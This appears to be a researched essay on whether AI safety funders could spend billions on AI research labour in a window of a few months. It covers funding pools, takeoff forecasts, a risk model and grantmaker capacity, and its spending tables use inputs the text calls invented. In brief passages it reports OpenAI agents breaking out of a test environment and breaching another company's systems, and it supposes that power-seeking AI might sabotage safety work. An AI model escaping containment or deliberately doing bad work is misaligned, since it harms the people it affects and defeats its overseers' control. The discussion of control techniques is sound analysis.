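# Could funders spend large AI safety reserves well in a window of a few months?

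## The plan to save money for AI research labour, and the doubt about it

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, whether through misuse or by pursuing goals their makers never intended. Outside the AI companies, philanthropists pay for much of this work, and most of their money goes to researchers, policy analysts and the staff of small nonprofits. Some funders and their advisers have begun to consider holding back billions of dollars until AI systems can do safety research well, then buying a great deal of that research in a short time, perhaps a few months.

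Ajeya Cotra and Rob Wiblin discussed the plan in October 2025, in an interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit with a podcast. Cotra was a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that then still went by the name Open Philanthropy, and had led its grants for technical safety research. Wiblin suggested that Coefficient's best move might be to have billions of dollars waiting and then to spend them extremely fast on computing power for AI systems to work with. Cotra compared this with present practice. More than 80% of Coefficient's grant money was paying salaries. In a few years AI systems might do the same mix of research, analysis and advocacy better than most of the people on those salaries, and then the money should mostly buy API credits or rented GPU time. (An API is the paid online connection through which a company lets customers run its models; a GPU is the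 type of chip that most AI models run on.)

AI labour is research work that AI systems do and that a funder pays for as computing time or model use. A reserve is philanthropic money that a funder holds back to spend on AI safety later. The window, which Cotra calls "crunch time", is the period in which AI can do trustworthy safety research but is not yet too dangerous to control.

### Why AI labour might be worth waiting for

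Human research grows slowly because a funder who wants twice as many safety researchers has to find them, and often has to find someone to found the organisation that employs them. Extra AI labour needs only more inference, which means running a trained model. Coefficient's AI team had 45 people at the time of the interview, and Cotra imagined it with the equivalent of 1,000 if AI systems could do the jobs.

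That alone does not explain why a funder should concentrate the spending in one period. Wiblin objected that funders should use AI as soon as it can help. Cotra partly agreed, but expected the window to differ from earlier years in two ways. First, little time might remain before AI systems became uncontrollable, so quick work would be worth more than slow work. Second, AI systems would be very good at AI research, so people could use them to improve models in the subjects where they lag. Today's models help most with programming and machine learning. Improving them at pandemic defence or policy design might take a deliberate effort, which would work best once AI systems could do most of it.

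OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all expect to use AI to make later AI safe, but Cotra noted that they give no figures for how much AI labour they will devote to this. A company with AI labour equivalent to 100,000 excellent researchers might put the equivalent of 100 on safety, because its competitors would be close behind. If so, outside money could add a lot to the total amount of safety research, especially on problems less related to the company's own products.

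The plan assumes that the window will exist, that people will notice it opening, and that it will last long enough for someone to act. Cotra said the plan would fail if AI went from useful to uncontrollable in days or weeks, or if AI systems became superb at improving AI while staying poor at everything else, including safety research. Cotra also wanted funders to act before the window opens. Coefficient was already buying model subscriptions and API credits for many grantees, and Cotra suggested that it account for these purchases separately and watch whether the share of its budget going to them was rising as fast as AI was improving. On that version of the plan, spending would build up to the large payments over time, which is less abrupt than releasing billions on a chosen day.

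### The doubt, and the idea of absorptive capacity

A funder could send $10 billion to a cloud computing company in an afternoon, but it might not get useful research in return. Wiblin imagined being in charge at Coefficient and hesitating, afraid that the early signs were false and that the $10 billion would achieve nothing. Cotra found this entirely plausible and added more practical obstacles. Coefficient built its approval process for much smaller grants. The leading company might keep its best models to itself, or charge a price based on what it could earn by using the chips for its own research. Having people check everything the AI systems produce would limit how fast the work could go, but without those checks they would be trusting systems that may have reasons to do the work badly.

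The limit these obstacles impose is called absorptive capacity, which is the amount a funder can spend in a given time before another dollar does too little good to be worth spending. The length of time matters because a field that could use $10 billion well over ten years might be able to use only a small part of that in six months.

Economists who study foreign aid use "absorptive capacity" in nearly the same sense. They mean the amount of aid a country can use productively before shortages of officials, skilled workers or infrastructure make the return on more aid too low. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) uses the term differently, for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it commercially.

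How much good is "too little" depends on what else the money could do. Many of the donors who might fund AI safety also care about global poverty, where there is a stronger case that very large sums could be spent well. In the Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work*, published in July 2026, one contributor argued that donors could spend $50 billion a year effectively, and another proposed a drive to develop and distribute new vaccines for diseases of the poorest. AI safety can currently absorb much less. By one informal estimate from 2026, the best remaining grants were already several times worse than the average grant, and doubling the yearly total would cut the value of the marginal dollar by about another half. Bulk purchases of AI labour attract funders because they might avoid this decline, but nobody has yet tried them at the scale of billions of dollars.

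Donors can take years to pay out money they have promised, and that money can take years more to become useful work, though discussions of AI philanthropy often overlook both delays. Donors can promise shares long before they sell any. When they do pay, the money may stay in a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor later recommends grants, and US law sets no yearly minimum for those grants. Grant recipients then have to do the research. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* describes a fairly fast case. In November 2025, Coefficient awarded about $36.6 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI brought in Redwood's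 chief scientist and two researchers from the evaluation group METR, who spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises. Redwood could do this because it already had a team with the right skills, whereas a new organisation with the same grant could not have.

Even simple giving runs into physical limits. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, gives the example of GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households that need a mobile phone to receive it. The charity spent months looking for what would stop it from growing quickly, then raised investment for a supply chain of cheap phones.

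### How much money there is

AI safety is still a small field. Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), a talk by the head of a funding platform, put yearly spending on safety in the hundreds of millions of dollars, against hundreds of billions on AI as a whole. Nonprofit spending on safety had reached roughly $1 billion a year by 2026. Much of that comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, on Coefficient's advice. In May, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), written for one of Coefficient's AI teams, projected about $1 billion of AI grants from Good Ventures in 2026. The total may be lower. According to The Next Web, Coefficient's chief executive later put its 2026 giving at $2 billion across all causes, half of it for global health charities. If AI took the other half, nothing would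 be left for animal welfare or any other cause.

Far more money could go to AI safety than is now being spent. Before Anthropic listed its shares, informal estimates ranged from about $40 billion to almost $100 billion, most of it in the company's stock. lukeprog similarly described dozens of philanthropists hoping to place tens of billions in grants and investments over the next several years, and warned that millions would go unspent because there were too few grantmakers. At the present rate of $1 billion a year, $40 billion would last forty years. Spending $10 billion in six months would require twenty times that rate.

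A larger, often-quoted estimate covers all charitable causes. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026), an essay by the head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, put the total at $370 billion, made up of about $220 billion for the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI, $90 billion for the pledges of Anthropic's founders, and $60 billion for Anthropic's employees. If donors spent a tenth of the total each year, charities would receive $37 billion more annually, and Ransohoff thought $100 billion a year possible with higher valuations and faster giving. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* compared the $37 billion with the 2025 cuts to US foreign aid, around $40 billion a year. Ransohoff doubted that American philanthropy as a whole would struggle to absorb another $50 billion a year, but thought it would be harder to find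 $50 billion worth of projects that these donors would want to fund.

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 changed the figures. The company sold shares at $83, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, and had by then set up a charitable pool that did not exist when Ransohoff wrote. *Voluntary, revocable* (Canelakes, 2026) traced what donors had committed and when they could sell. The table values the Anthropic shares at the offer price and keeps Ransohoff's figure for OpenAI.

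| Pool | Rough value | How firm it is | When it can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $220 billion | The foundation owns the shares | At least $1 billion planned for 2026 |
| Pledge by Anthropic's seven founders | $112 billion | Not binding | Part from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic has put in the shares, and owns the fund | No timetable yet |
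| Anthropic employees' pledged shares and the company's match | $66 billion | Pledged through a company programme | Mostly from spring 2027 |

Together these come to about $470 billion, but none of the pools is reserved for AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation has appointed Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, to run a programme on "AI resilience" (Associated Press, 2026), and has also hired a head of grants for health and the life sciences. Anthropic's founders have not decided who will receive their money, and the company calls their pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its filing for the listing. Its employees' interests range from animal welfare to global health. The estimates of $40 billion to $100 billion for AI safety are therefore guesses about what a few thousand people will decide to fund.

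The values move with share prices. In January 2026 Fortune (2026) cited a Forbes estimate of about $3.7 billion for each Anthropic founder, which would have made the pledge worth some $21 billion, less than a fifth of its value at the November offer price. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and at $87.64 two sessions later. By 4 December they stood about 45% above the offer price, according to a later report in the same magazine, and at that level the table's total would be nearer $580 billion. The Next Web argued that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for scrutinising AI companies just when scrutiny mattered more. This danger is perhaps smaller for a reserve than for yearly grants, because investors are likely to value AI companies highly when AI can do first-rate research.

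### What can be sold, and when

Donors cannot use pledged shares to buy API credits while the shares are locked. Most Anthropic employees must wait up to 180 days after the listing to sell, until about the middle of May 2027, though Canelakes notes that the company's first-quarter results could end the wait sooner. About half the staff take part in the donation programme, in which Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each share pledged by newer staff. The founders must wait up to 365 days. Even then, they will need time to sell at a good price, because the $112 billion they have promised is more than the $81.3 billion Anthropic raised in the largest share offering on record.

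The OpenAI Foundation holds the largest stake and is spending it slowly. Mentat's *A $130B nonprofit that gave away $7.5M* reports that the foundation has no legal minimum annual payout, while *Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* says it must pay out 5% a year. The first account fits the foundation's plans better, because it has announced at least $1 billion for 2026, whereas 5% of its $220 billion would be $11 billion.

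That leaves Good Ventures as the most likely source of a reserve that funders could spend soon, since most of its money comes from Facebook shares. Moskovitz and Tuna also invested early in Anthropic. Pollard reports that they moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025 without disclosing which one. According to lukeprog, many employees of the leading AI companies expected in May 2026 that AI would take over AI research entirely within a year or two. If they are right, the window could open while the Anthropic founders are still waiting to sell.

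## How long the window might last and how much could be spent in it

A reserve is only useful if the window stays open long enough for a funder to spend it. Forecasters disagree about how long that will be, and most of them estimate a slightly different period, from AI that can automate AI research to AI that nobody can control. The window is probably only part of that period.

### Estimates of the length

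In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra estimated that the window would last about 12 months by default, from when AI has almost fully automated AI research at a leading company until AI is far beyond human ability. Automated researchers might make ten to thirty years' worth of ordinary progress in a year or two, or even in six months. Cotra thought spending heavily on AI labour made sense only if the window would last at least six months to a year without any deliberate slowdown.

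The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses more exact milestones. It measures the time from the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for code, to top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The group's working figure for this period is 18 months at full speed. Its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, went from full coding automation to superintelligence within 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that real progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the same transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

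In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) revised the group's model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* to simulate the training of each leading AI system, because a company has to train a new system to benefit from most software improvements. This made very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead went further and gave each simulated takeoff a 25% chance of having a minimum length of six months, reasoning that real research has more steps that must happen in order than any simple model includes. Lifland adjusted towards faster takeoffs, expecting AI to speed up chip design and production too, which the model leaves out.

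The forecasts then moved sharply in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. If both arrive by then, they could be only months apart. The update also used a toy model by Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In that model, superintelligence arrives in around a year if better software alone, without more chips, can keep progress accelerating.

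Other people have reached similar figures by judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause, though his survey of reactions also found many sceptics. Worried forecasters therefore expect roughly six months to a year and a half at full speed. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them were reacting to the same report on Anthropic, and none of them has measured when AI safety research becomes trustworthy.

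### What a slowdown would add

Given a clear early warning, Cotra would vote to make the transition at least ten times longer than the default, so that it took ten or twenty years. Cotra preferred a slow, steady climb to a ten-year halt followed by a jump. A funder with ten or twenty years would hardly need special preparations, but Cotra acknowledged that people might gain only two extra months.

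The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, worked out what a year's delay could buy. Gan modelled an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. The model covers the takeoff from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI, and catastrophe in it means an irreversible loss of human control. At any moment the monthly danger is

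(h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

where h is the danger of having the current AI in use, k is the danger of each step towards a stronger one, speed is how fast capability is rising, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the danger. Both h and k grow as AI becomes more capable.

Gan assumed an 18-month takeoff at full speed and a 75% chance of catastrophe, both taken from the AI Futures Project's judgements. Computing power doubles every six months and stronger AI does research faster, so capability rises slowly for a year and then quickly. The company covers the upper half of the capability range in roughly the last three months, when three-quarters of the total danger occurs. A funder in this scenario would see slow change for most of the window, then very rapid change just before it closed.

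Gan then asked whether a regulator could promise both to keep monthly risk under a ceiling and that no milestone would arrive more than 12 months late. Gan set the risk ceiling at about 1.6% per company for three companies. The 12-month limit comes from the AI Futures Project's estimate that a rival country, now four to eight months behind, would need about a year to catch up if the leaders stopped.

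Without any safety knowledge, the danger from the final AI would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research would have to halve it nearly six times. If the company uses all its computing power for safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, 18 from the normal takeoff and 12 from the permitted delay. It therefore cannot keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumed.

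The company could keep both promises by spending the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then following the original development path a year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so it needs only an eighth of it to develop at the original pace and can put the rest into safety. This works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%.

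At full speed, the monthly danger first passes Gan's ceiling after 13.1 months. If AI becomes too dangerous to use at that point, the window in this scenario lasts at most 13 months by default. The year of safety research would keep the danger under the ceiling for the whole 30 months, more than doubling the funder's time.

In Gan's model, an early pause adds little risk because the AI already in use is not very dangerous, and what people learn protects them from every later system. If safety research keeps its usual share of computing power, a short pause stops being worthwhile after month 15.9, because by then even running the current AI is too dangerous. Waiting can be better if stronger AI makes safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge goes out of date. The best start for a 12-month pause then moves to month 9.2, but this lowers the chance of catastrophe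 only from 30% to 27%. These results give a funder some reason to spend early in the window, although the model contains no outside funders and all its safety researchers use the company's own chips.

Gan says the magnitudes are judgements, and they depend heavily on a productivity figure that nobody has measured. The 75% estimate is far above the 5% to 10% that AI researchers typically give in surveys. The arithmetic linking a ceiling, a deadline and the speed of safety research holds whatever the true numbers are.

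The slowdown companies have offered is smaller. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable but proposed laws that would, among other things, limit how fast AI can improve itself. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh reports in *AI* (2026) that the law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) adds that the delay could grow over time.

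During the wait, Anthropic's rule bars a new model only from research aimed at making future models more capable, so the company could still use it for safety research, as the plan for a reserve requires. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) called 14 days hopelessly inadequate and optimistically supposed that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, enough to double a year-long window. These totals are upper limits, because companies could do other work while they waited, and a company that waits alone may lose its lead to one that does not.

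Anthropic has delayed its next model by six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" and that more than 100 staff are moving to safety work. Six weeks would be about a quarter of a six-month window.

### How there could be no window

Besides a sudden jump to uncontrollable AI, Cotra worried about AI that is good only at AI research. Such systems might search through possible designs almost blindly until they found one that quickly became a general superintelligence. Funders would know for months that progress was accelerating, yet have no AI labour worth buying. Cotra thought much technical safety research would avoid this problem because it closely resembles ordinary machine learning, and the people Cotra knew who were getting large speed-ups from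 AI were safety researchers. Moral philosophy, negotiation and policy design look less like machine learning, so the window could never open for them even if it is long for technical safety research.

Dangerous AI capabilities could also arrive before the capabilities needed to defend against them. Wiblin's example was a specialised AI that can design new viruses, built before any AI understands medicine and society well enough to work out countermeasures. Even good ideas might come too late if they require physical goods such as protective equipment, which take time to manufacture and stockpile.

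AI systems might also be capable enough but untrustworthy. An AI that wanted power for itself would have reason to do bad work on alignment, and also on pandemic defence if it might later want to threaten people with a pandemic. If nobody could detect or prevent this, more capable AI would only make the problem worse, and the window would never open. Cotra was fairly optimistic that control techniques, which get useful work from an AI without trusting it, would succeed with early systems. Lifland and colleagues are more pessimistic about later systems, and think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher.

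### Why its start is hard to date

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 between January and April 2026. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. By November, the whole team thought 2027 was likely. A funder who had planned around any of these dates would have had to revise the plan within months.

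The November change came mainly from an 11-week study of Anthropic by the evaluation group METR. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises the results. METR combined many test scores into a single index and found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. On those figures, AI has raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its old rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Under the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's August model, the chance of such a large effect by November was less than 4%.

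Measurements of how much AI helps individual programmers disagree even more. The AI Futures Project collected several in its August update. Anthropic's staff reported in April that AI made them four times as productive at coding, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. A METR study found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as productive, though METR thought this too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. One researcher privately estimated 1.7 times for AI research labour as a whole. If AI makes programmers four times as productive, the window may be opening now, but at 1.04 times today's AI hardly helps them.

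Cotra did not expect benchmarks to make anyone sound the alarm, because they reach their maximum scores long before AI becomes dangerous. The clearest sign would be faster discovery inside the companies, but this comes late and outsiders may not see it. METR's public report leaves out the evidence for one of its main conclusions, that faster growth in computing power does not explain the speed-up. The window opens when AI does safety research that people can trust, and none of these figures measures whether it does. The window could be considered open already if useful but closely checked work counts, but AI has not yet met Cotra's stricter standard of almost fully automating AI research.

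### How much fits into six months

A short calculation shows what these uncertainties do to a funder's plans. For each way of spending, it needs four numbers:

- T, the length of the window in months;
- L, the lead time between the decision to spend and the first useful work;
- g, the ramp time, in which spending rises steadily from nothing to its full rate;
- r, the full rate, in dollars a month.

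A funder who decides on the day the window opens gets nothing for the first L months. Over the next g months spending averages half the full rate, so the ramp costs as much as g/2 months of full spending. If the window is long enough to finish the ramp, total spending is

r(T − L − g/2), when T is at least L + g.

If the window closes partway through the ramp, spending has had T − L months to grow and has reached only the fraction (T − L)/g of its full rate. The average is half of that, so the total is

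r(T − L)²/(2g), when T lies between L and L + g.

If T is less than L, the total is zero.

Suppose a funder has a $10 billion reserve and four ways to spend it: grants to existing organisations, grants to start new ones, API credits, and rent for a large cluster of GPUs. The inputs in the table are all invented to show how the calculation works. Real lead times depend on how quickly grantmakers can approve grants, how quickly people can build organisations, and how much computing power is for sale.

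| Way of spending | Lead time L (months) | Ramp time g (months) | Full rate r ($m a month) | Spent if T = 6 ($m) | Spent if T = 5 ($m) | Spent if T = 12 ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing organisations | 1 | 2 | 200 | 800 | 600 | 2,000 |
| New organisations | 4 | 6 | 100 | 33 | 8 | 500 |
| API use | 0.5 | 1 | 500 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 5,500 |
| Rented cluster | 5 | 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 0 | 6,500 |
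| Total | | | | 3,833 | 2,608 | 14,500 |

If the window lasts six months, the funder spends about $3.8 billion and has more than $6 billion left when it closes. Almost two-thirds of the money spent goes to API use. The cluster could absorb twice as much each month as API use, but it starts so late that it receives only a fifth as much in total. New organisations account for very little of the spending, because they have been working for only two months when the window closes and have reached a third of their full rate.

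Research that finishes on the last day may be useless, since someone has to read it, check it and act on it. If the work must finish a month early to be useful, T falls to 5 and the total to $2.6 billion, none of which goes to the cluster. A funder who hesitates for a month before deciding that the window has opened loses the same amount. If both happen, the funder has four useful months and spends $1.9 billion, half the original total.

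The $10 billion reserve runs out only if the window lasts at least about nine and a half months. In any shorter window, doubling the reserve to $20 billion would not let the funder spend more. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time from the six-month case.

| Change | New total ($bn) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.8 |
| Window lasts 9 months | 9.1 |
| Window lasts 3 months | 1.2 |
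| Cluster's lead time falls from 5 months to 2 | 6.8 |
| API use can absorb twice as much a month | 6.3 |
| Existing organisations can absorb twice as much a month | 4.6 |
| All four ramp times halve | 4.3 |
| New organisations' lead time falls from 4 months to 1 | 4.0 |
| New organisations can absorb twice as much a month | 3.9 |

The length of the window matters most because it affects every way of spending at once, but a funder has little control over it. Cutting lead time is more promising. Once a way of spending can reach its full rate, each month cut from its lead time adds a full month's spending, while a month cut from its ramp adds half as much. The formulas depend only on the difference between the window's length, T, and the lead time, L, so for the cluster, signing a contract a month sooner adds as much spending as persuading the whole industry to slow down for one more month.

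The best thing to prepare therefore also depends on how long the window lasts. In three months, API use accounts for $1 billion of the $1.2 billion total and the cluster for none of it. In twelve months, the cluster could take more than any other option. The calculation assumes that every dollar is equally useful, whichever way it is spent and however much has already been spent, although returns are likely to fall as spending speeds up. It also assumes that the four ways of spending do not compete for the same staff or chips. If they do, the real total would be lower than $3.8 billion even with these inputs.

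## How fast grantmakers can move money

The calculation above assumed that existing organisations could start useful work one month after a funder decided to spend. The funder's grantmakers would need much of that month to investigate proposals and recommend which ones to fund. Their grantmaking throughput, meaning the value of the grants they can investigate, approve and pay out in a given time, limits how quickly the funder can spend a reserve through grants.

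### From first contact to payment

At Coefficient, a grant usually begins when a fairly junior staff member hears of an opportunity from a contact or through an open call, such as Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical safety research. In the process Cotra described to 80,000 Hours, this investigator gathered enough material to convince a manager, who had to convince someone more senior. A proposal went through two or three layers of approval, sometimes four. Along the way, the investigator might ask for a different budget, suggest a new hire, or tie later payments to milestones.

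Grantees have to wait for their money after a grant is approved. In its call for AI governance proposals, Open Philanthropy made every award conditional on legal checks before payment. It also expected to fund projects inside for-profit companies only rarely, for logistical reasons. Those logistics could slow a funder down if some of the best safety teams turn out to be companies.

Coefficient Giving has shortened this process since Cotra described it. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) explains that a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator. Staff have also cut steps that caused delay, especially for grants that are clearly good enough. They approved one $10 million grant within 12 days of the first conversation, to help the Fields Medal winner Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians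 to work on AI safety. Coefficient chose that example to show its speed and has not published an average approval time.

Few other funders publish their decision times. In 2026, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* called for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer. Applicants could expect a first reply within four weeks and a final decision within eight, perhaps much sooner, and most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) hires temporary grantmakers who investigate for a month or two, according to the writer Scott Alexander, who has sometimes been one of them. The team behind Lightcone Commons, a platform that matches donors with paid evaluators, says charitable grants in general take six months or more on average, though the team has an interest in making the alternatives look slow.

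A six-month grantmaking process would use up a six-month window. An eight-week process would use almost a third of it, and the recipient would still have to do the research.

### Deciding to spend a billion dollars

In Coefficient's ordinary process, the most junior person involved often knows the proposal best, and the managers above work from a summary. This saves senior people's time on a $1 million grant. But Cotra did not think anyone would trust a junior employee to decide that Coefficient should spend $1 billion on one line of automated research. Senior people would first want to understand the research themselves, or hear from someone whose judgement they already trusted. Cotra did not know what the process for such large grants should look like.

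Coefficient can commit billions when an experienced adviser chooses the programmes. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced that Coefficient and Good Ventures would give that sum to programmes chosen by GiveWell, which has spent nearly two decades analysing which global health programmes work best. They had already raised their 2026 commitment to $1 billion in July. Their staff did not need to investigate every programme, and GiveWell has until the end of 2028 to direct the money. AI safety has no evaluator with a comparable record, and in a short window the funder would have only weeks to reach its own judgement.

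Leaders might also hesitate because, as Wiblin said, they fear a false alarm. A wasted $10 billion would be easier to see than the research a funder failed to buy by waiting too long. Cotra thought the decision would be easier if Coefficient had by then automated most of its own work, since its leaders would know from daily experience how good AI had become. The decision would be harder if AI were excellent at mathematics or technical safety research but still made horrible mistakes at grantmaking. Spending heavily on those kinds of research would then be right, but leaders would not have that daily experience to persuade them.

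Under the invented inputs from the previous section, a false alarm could be fairly cheap. A funder that starts all four ways of spending on the day of the alarm would spend only about $60 million in the first month, because most of them would not yet be running. Waiting a month for better evidence would reduce spending in a real six-month window by $1.2 billion. If a month is long enough to tell a real alarm from a false one, and a wasted dollar is as bad as a useful dollar left unspent, starting at once is better when the chance that the window has opened is above about 5%.

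This applies only to spending that the funder can stop. A contract for a large cluster might commit the funder to paying $1 billion a month even if the alarm turned out to be false, so leaders would have better reason to hesitate before signing one.

### The case that staff are the limit

Coefficient's leaders have said repeatedly that they are short of people, not money. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance there, estimated in May 2026 that a new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Coefficient often hired fewer people in a hiring round than it had planned, and some grantees that could use more money were waiting for someone to investigate them.

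Muehlhauser's colleagues also closed a call for proposals to spend more time on active grantmaking, which means finding a gap in the field, designing a project to fill it and recruiting someone to lead it. This takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money might take years to spend, although Coefficient is 80,000 Hours' main funder and Coefficient staff contributed to the review.

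This field has very few grantmakers. In a quick count, Julian Hazell, who left Coefficient in early 2026, found 30 to 60 people worldwide who investigate and recommend AI safety grants. With programme leaders and advisers, the number is perhaps 70 to 90. A hiring notice from Coefficient Giving (2026) gives a lower rate than Muehlhauser's, at least $10 million a year for the average grantmaker, though many move over $50 million in their first year. Coefficient's technical safety team had three investigators in late 2025 and made more than $140 million of grants that year, or about $47 million each.

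The table shows what 50 grantmakers could move in six months at each of these rates.

| Money moved per person per year | Source of the rate | Total for 50 people in six months |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Coefficient's average, at the least | $0.25 billion |
| $30 million | Muehlhauser's lower figure | $0.75 billion |
| $47 million | Coefficient's technical safety team in 2025 | $1.2 billion |
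| $100 million | Muehlhauser's higher figure | $2.5 billion |
| $400 million | What a $10 billion reserve would require | $10 billion |

To spend $10 billion, each of the 50 grantmakers would have to grant $200 million in six months. That is four times what Muehlhauser's higher figure implies, and they would have to stop making all their other grants.

But these rates can change quickly. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in all of 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. Six months at the August pace would total $2.1 billion from one funder, near the top of the range that Muehlhauser's figures give for the whole field. Coefficient reached that pace partly by approving grants faster and making them larger, so hiring is not the only way to move more money. Spending $10 billion in six months would still take almost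 five times the August pace, and a few very large grants may account for much of a single month's total.

### The dispute over the shortage

Many who replied to lukeprog doubted that the shortage was what it seemed. Alexander said five organisations could each use an extra $10 million well: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. SFF's temporary grantmakers send millions to groups like these because the groups seem good and underfunded. Alexander argued that Coefficient should be able to make such judgements too if they are easy, and that SFF may be doing harm if they are hard.

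Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation can have a funding gap for several reasons. It may want money from someone other than Coefficient, or its uses for more money may be good but worse than Coefficient's other options. It may also have found good uses for more money soon after its last grant, or be waiting for an investigator to become available. He added that most of the new hires' time would go to strategy and active grantmaking, whereas SFF, as far as he knew, almost always responds to applications. Another commenter said Coefficient had already funded almost all of Alexander's five examples, most of them within the past year.

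Alexander's point seems strong for ordinary giving, since at least some of those gaps exist only because nobody has had time to look. It is weaker for a large reserve. Five grants of $10 million come to $50 million, which is half a percent of $10 billion, and a funder would need a thousand opportunities of that size to spend it all.

Marcus Abramovitch questioned whether grantmakers are in short supply. He extrapolated from earlier estimates that about 1,400 people work full time on AI safety. With 50 grantmakers, that is 28 people per grantmaker, or about three organisations if the average organisation employs ten people. Many of the 1,400 also work for AI companies or governments and don't need grants. Renewals should be quick because the funder already knows the recipient.

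A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the better comparison was with the people who could work on AI safety if someone funded them. Much of grantmakers' work is drawing these people in. Even renewals can take time, because grantmakers advise on plans and help with important hires. Abramovitch was not convinced, and suggested that if evaluating and creating projects is harder than finding money for them, perhaps some grantmakers should run projects themselves.

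Both were thinking of grants that mainly pay people. A $10 billion reserve spent over six months comes to about $7 million for each of Abramovitch's 1,400 workers, far more than funders could spend on salaries. Most of the money would have to buy AI labour, and a grantmaker can move much more money by approving a large computing budget for a trusted team than by helping to found a small nonprofit.

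Aaron Scher, another commenter, thought that Coefficient's main difficulty was too few strong applicants. In that case, hiring would help only if active grantmaking works, and Scher wanted evidence that it does. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, had said earlier that too little staff capacity had held the team back, but also that when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few that were both excellent and ready to start. The technical safety team's later growth is evidence against Scher's view. The team roughly tripled its staff over the following year, and its grants grew from $40 million to over $140 million without, by its own estimate, a noticeable fall in the good each dollar did.

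Coefficient also has plenty of applicants. It extended its May 2026 deadline because it had too few, but it had received more than 1,500 applications by the end, according to a rejection letter that one candidate posted. Muehlhauser said that several people hired straight from university had moved large sums within 18 months. But he also said that managers could take on only so many beginners, and that Coefficient would not hire anyone below its standard. Several commenters found it odd to keep the standard that high if it left millions of dollars unspent. They have a point, but a poor grantmaker also takes up a manager's time, and managers would have no time to spare for training in a window of a few months.

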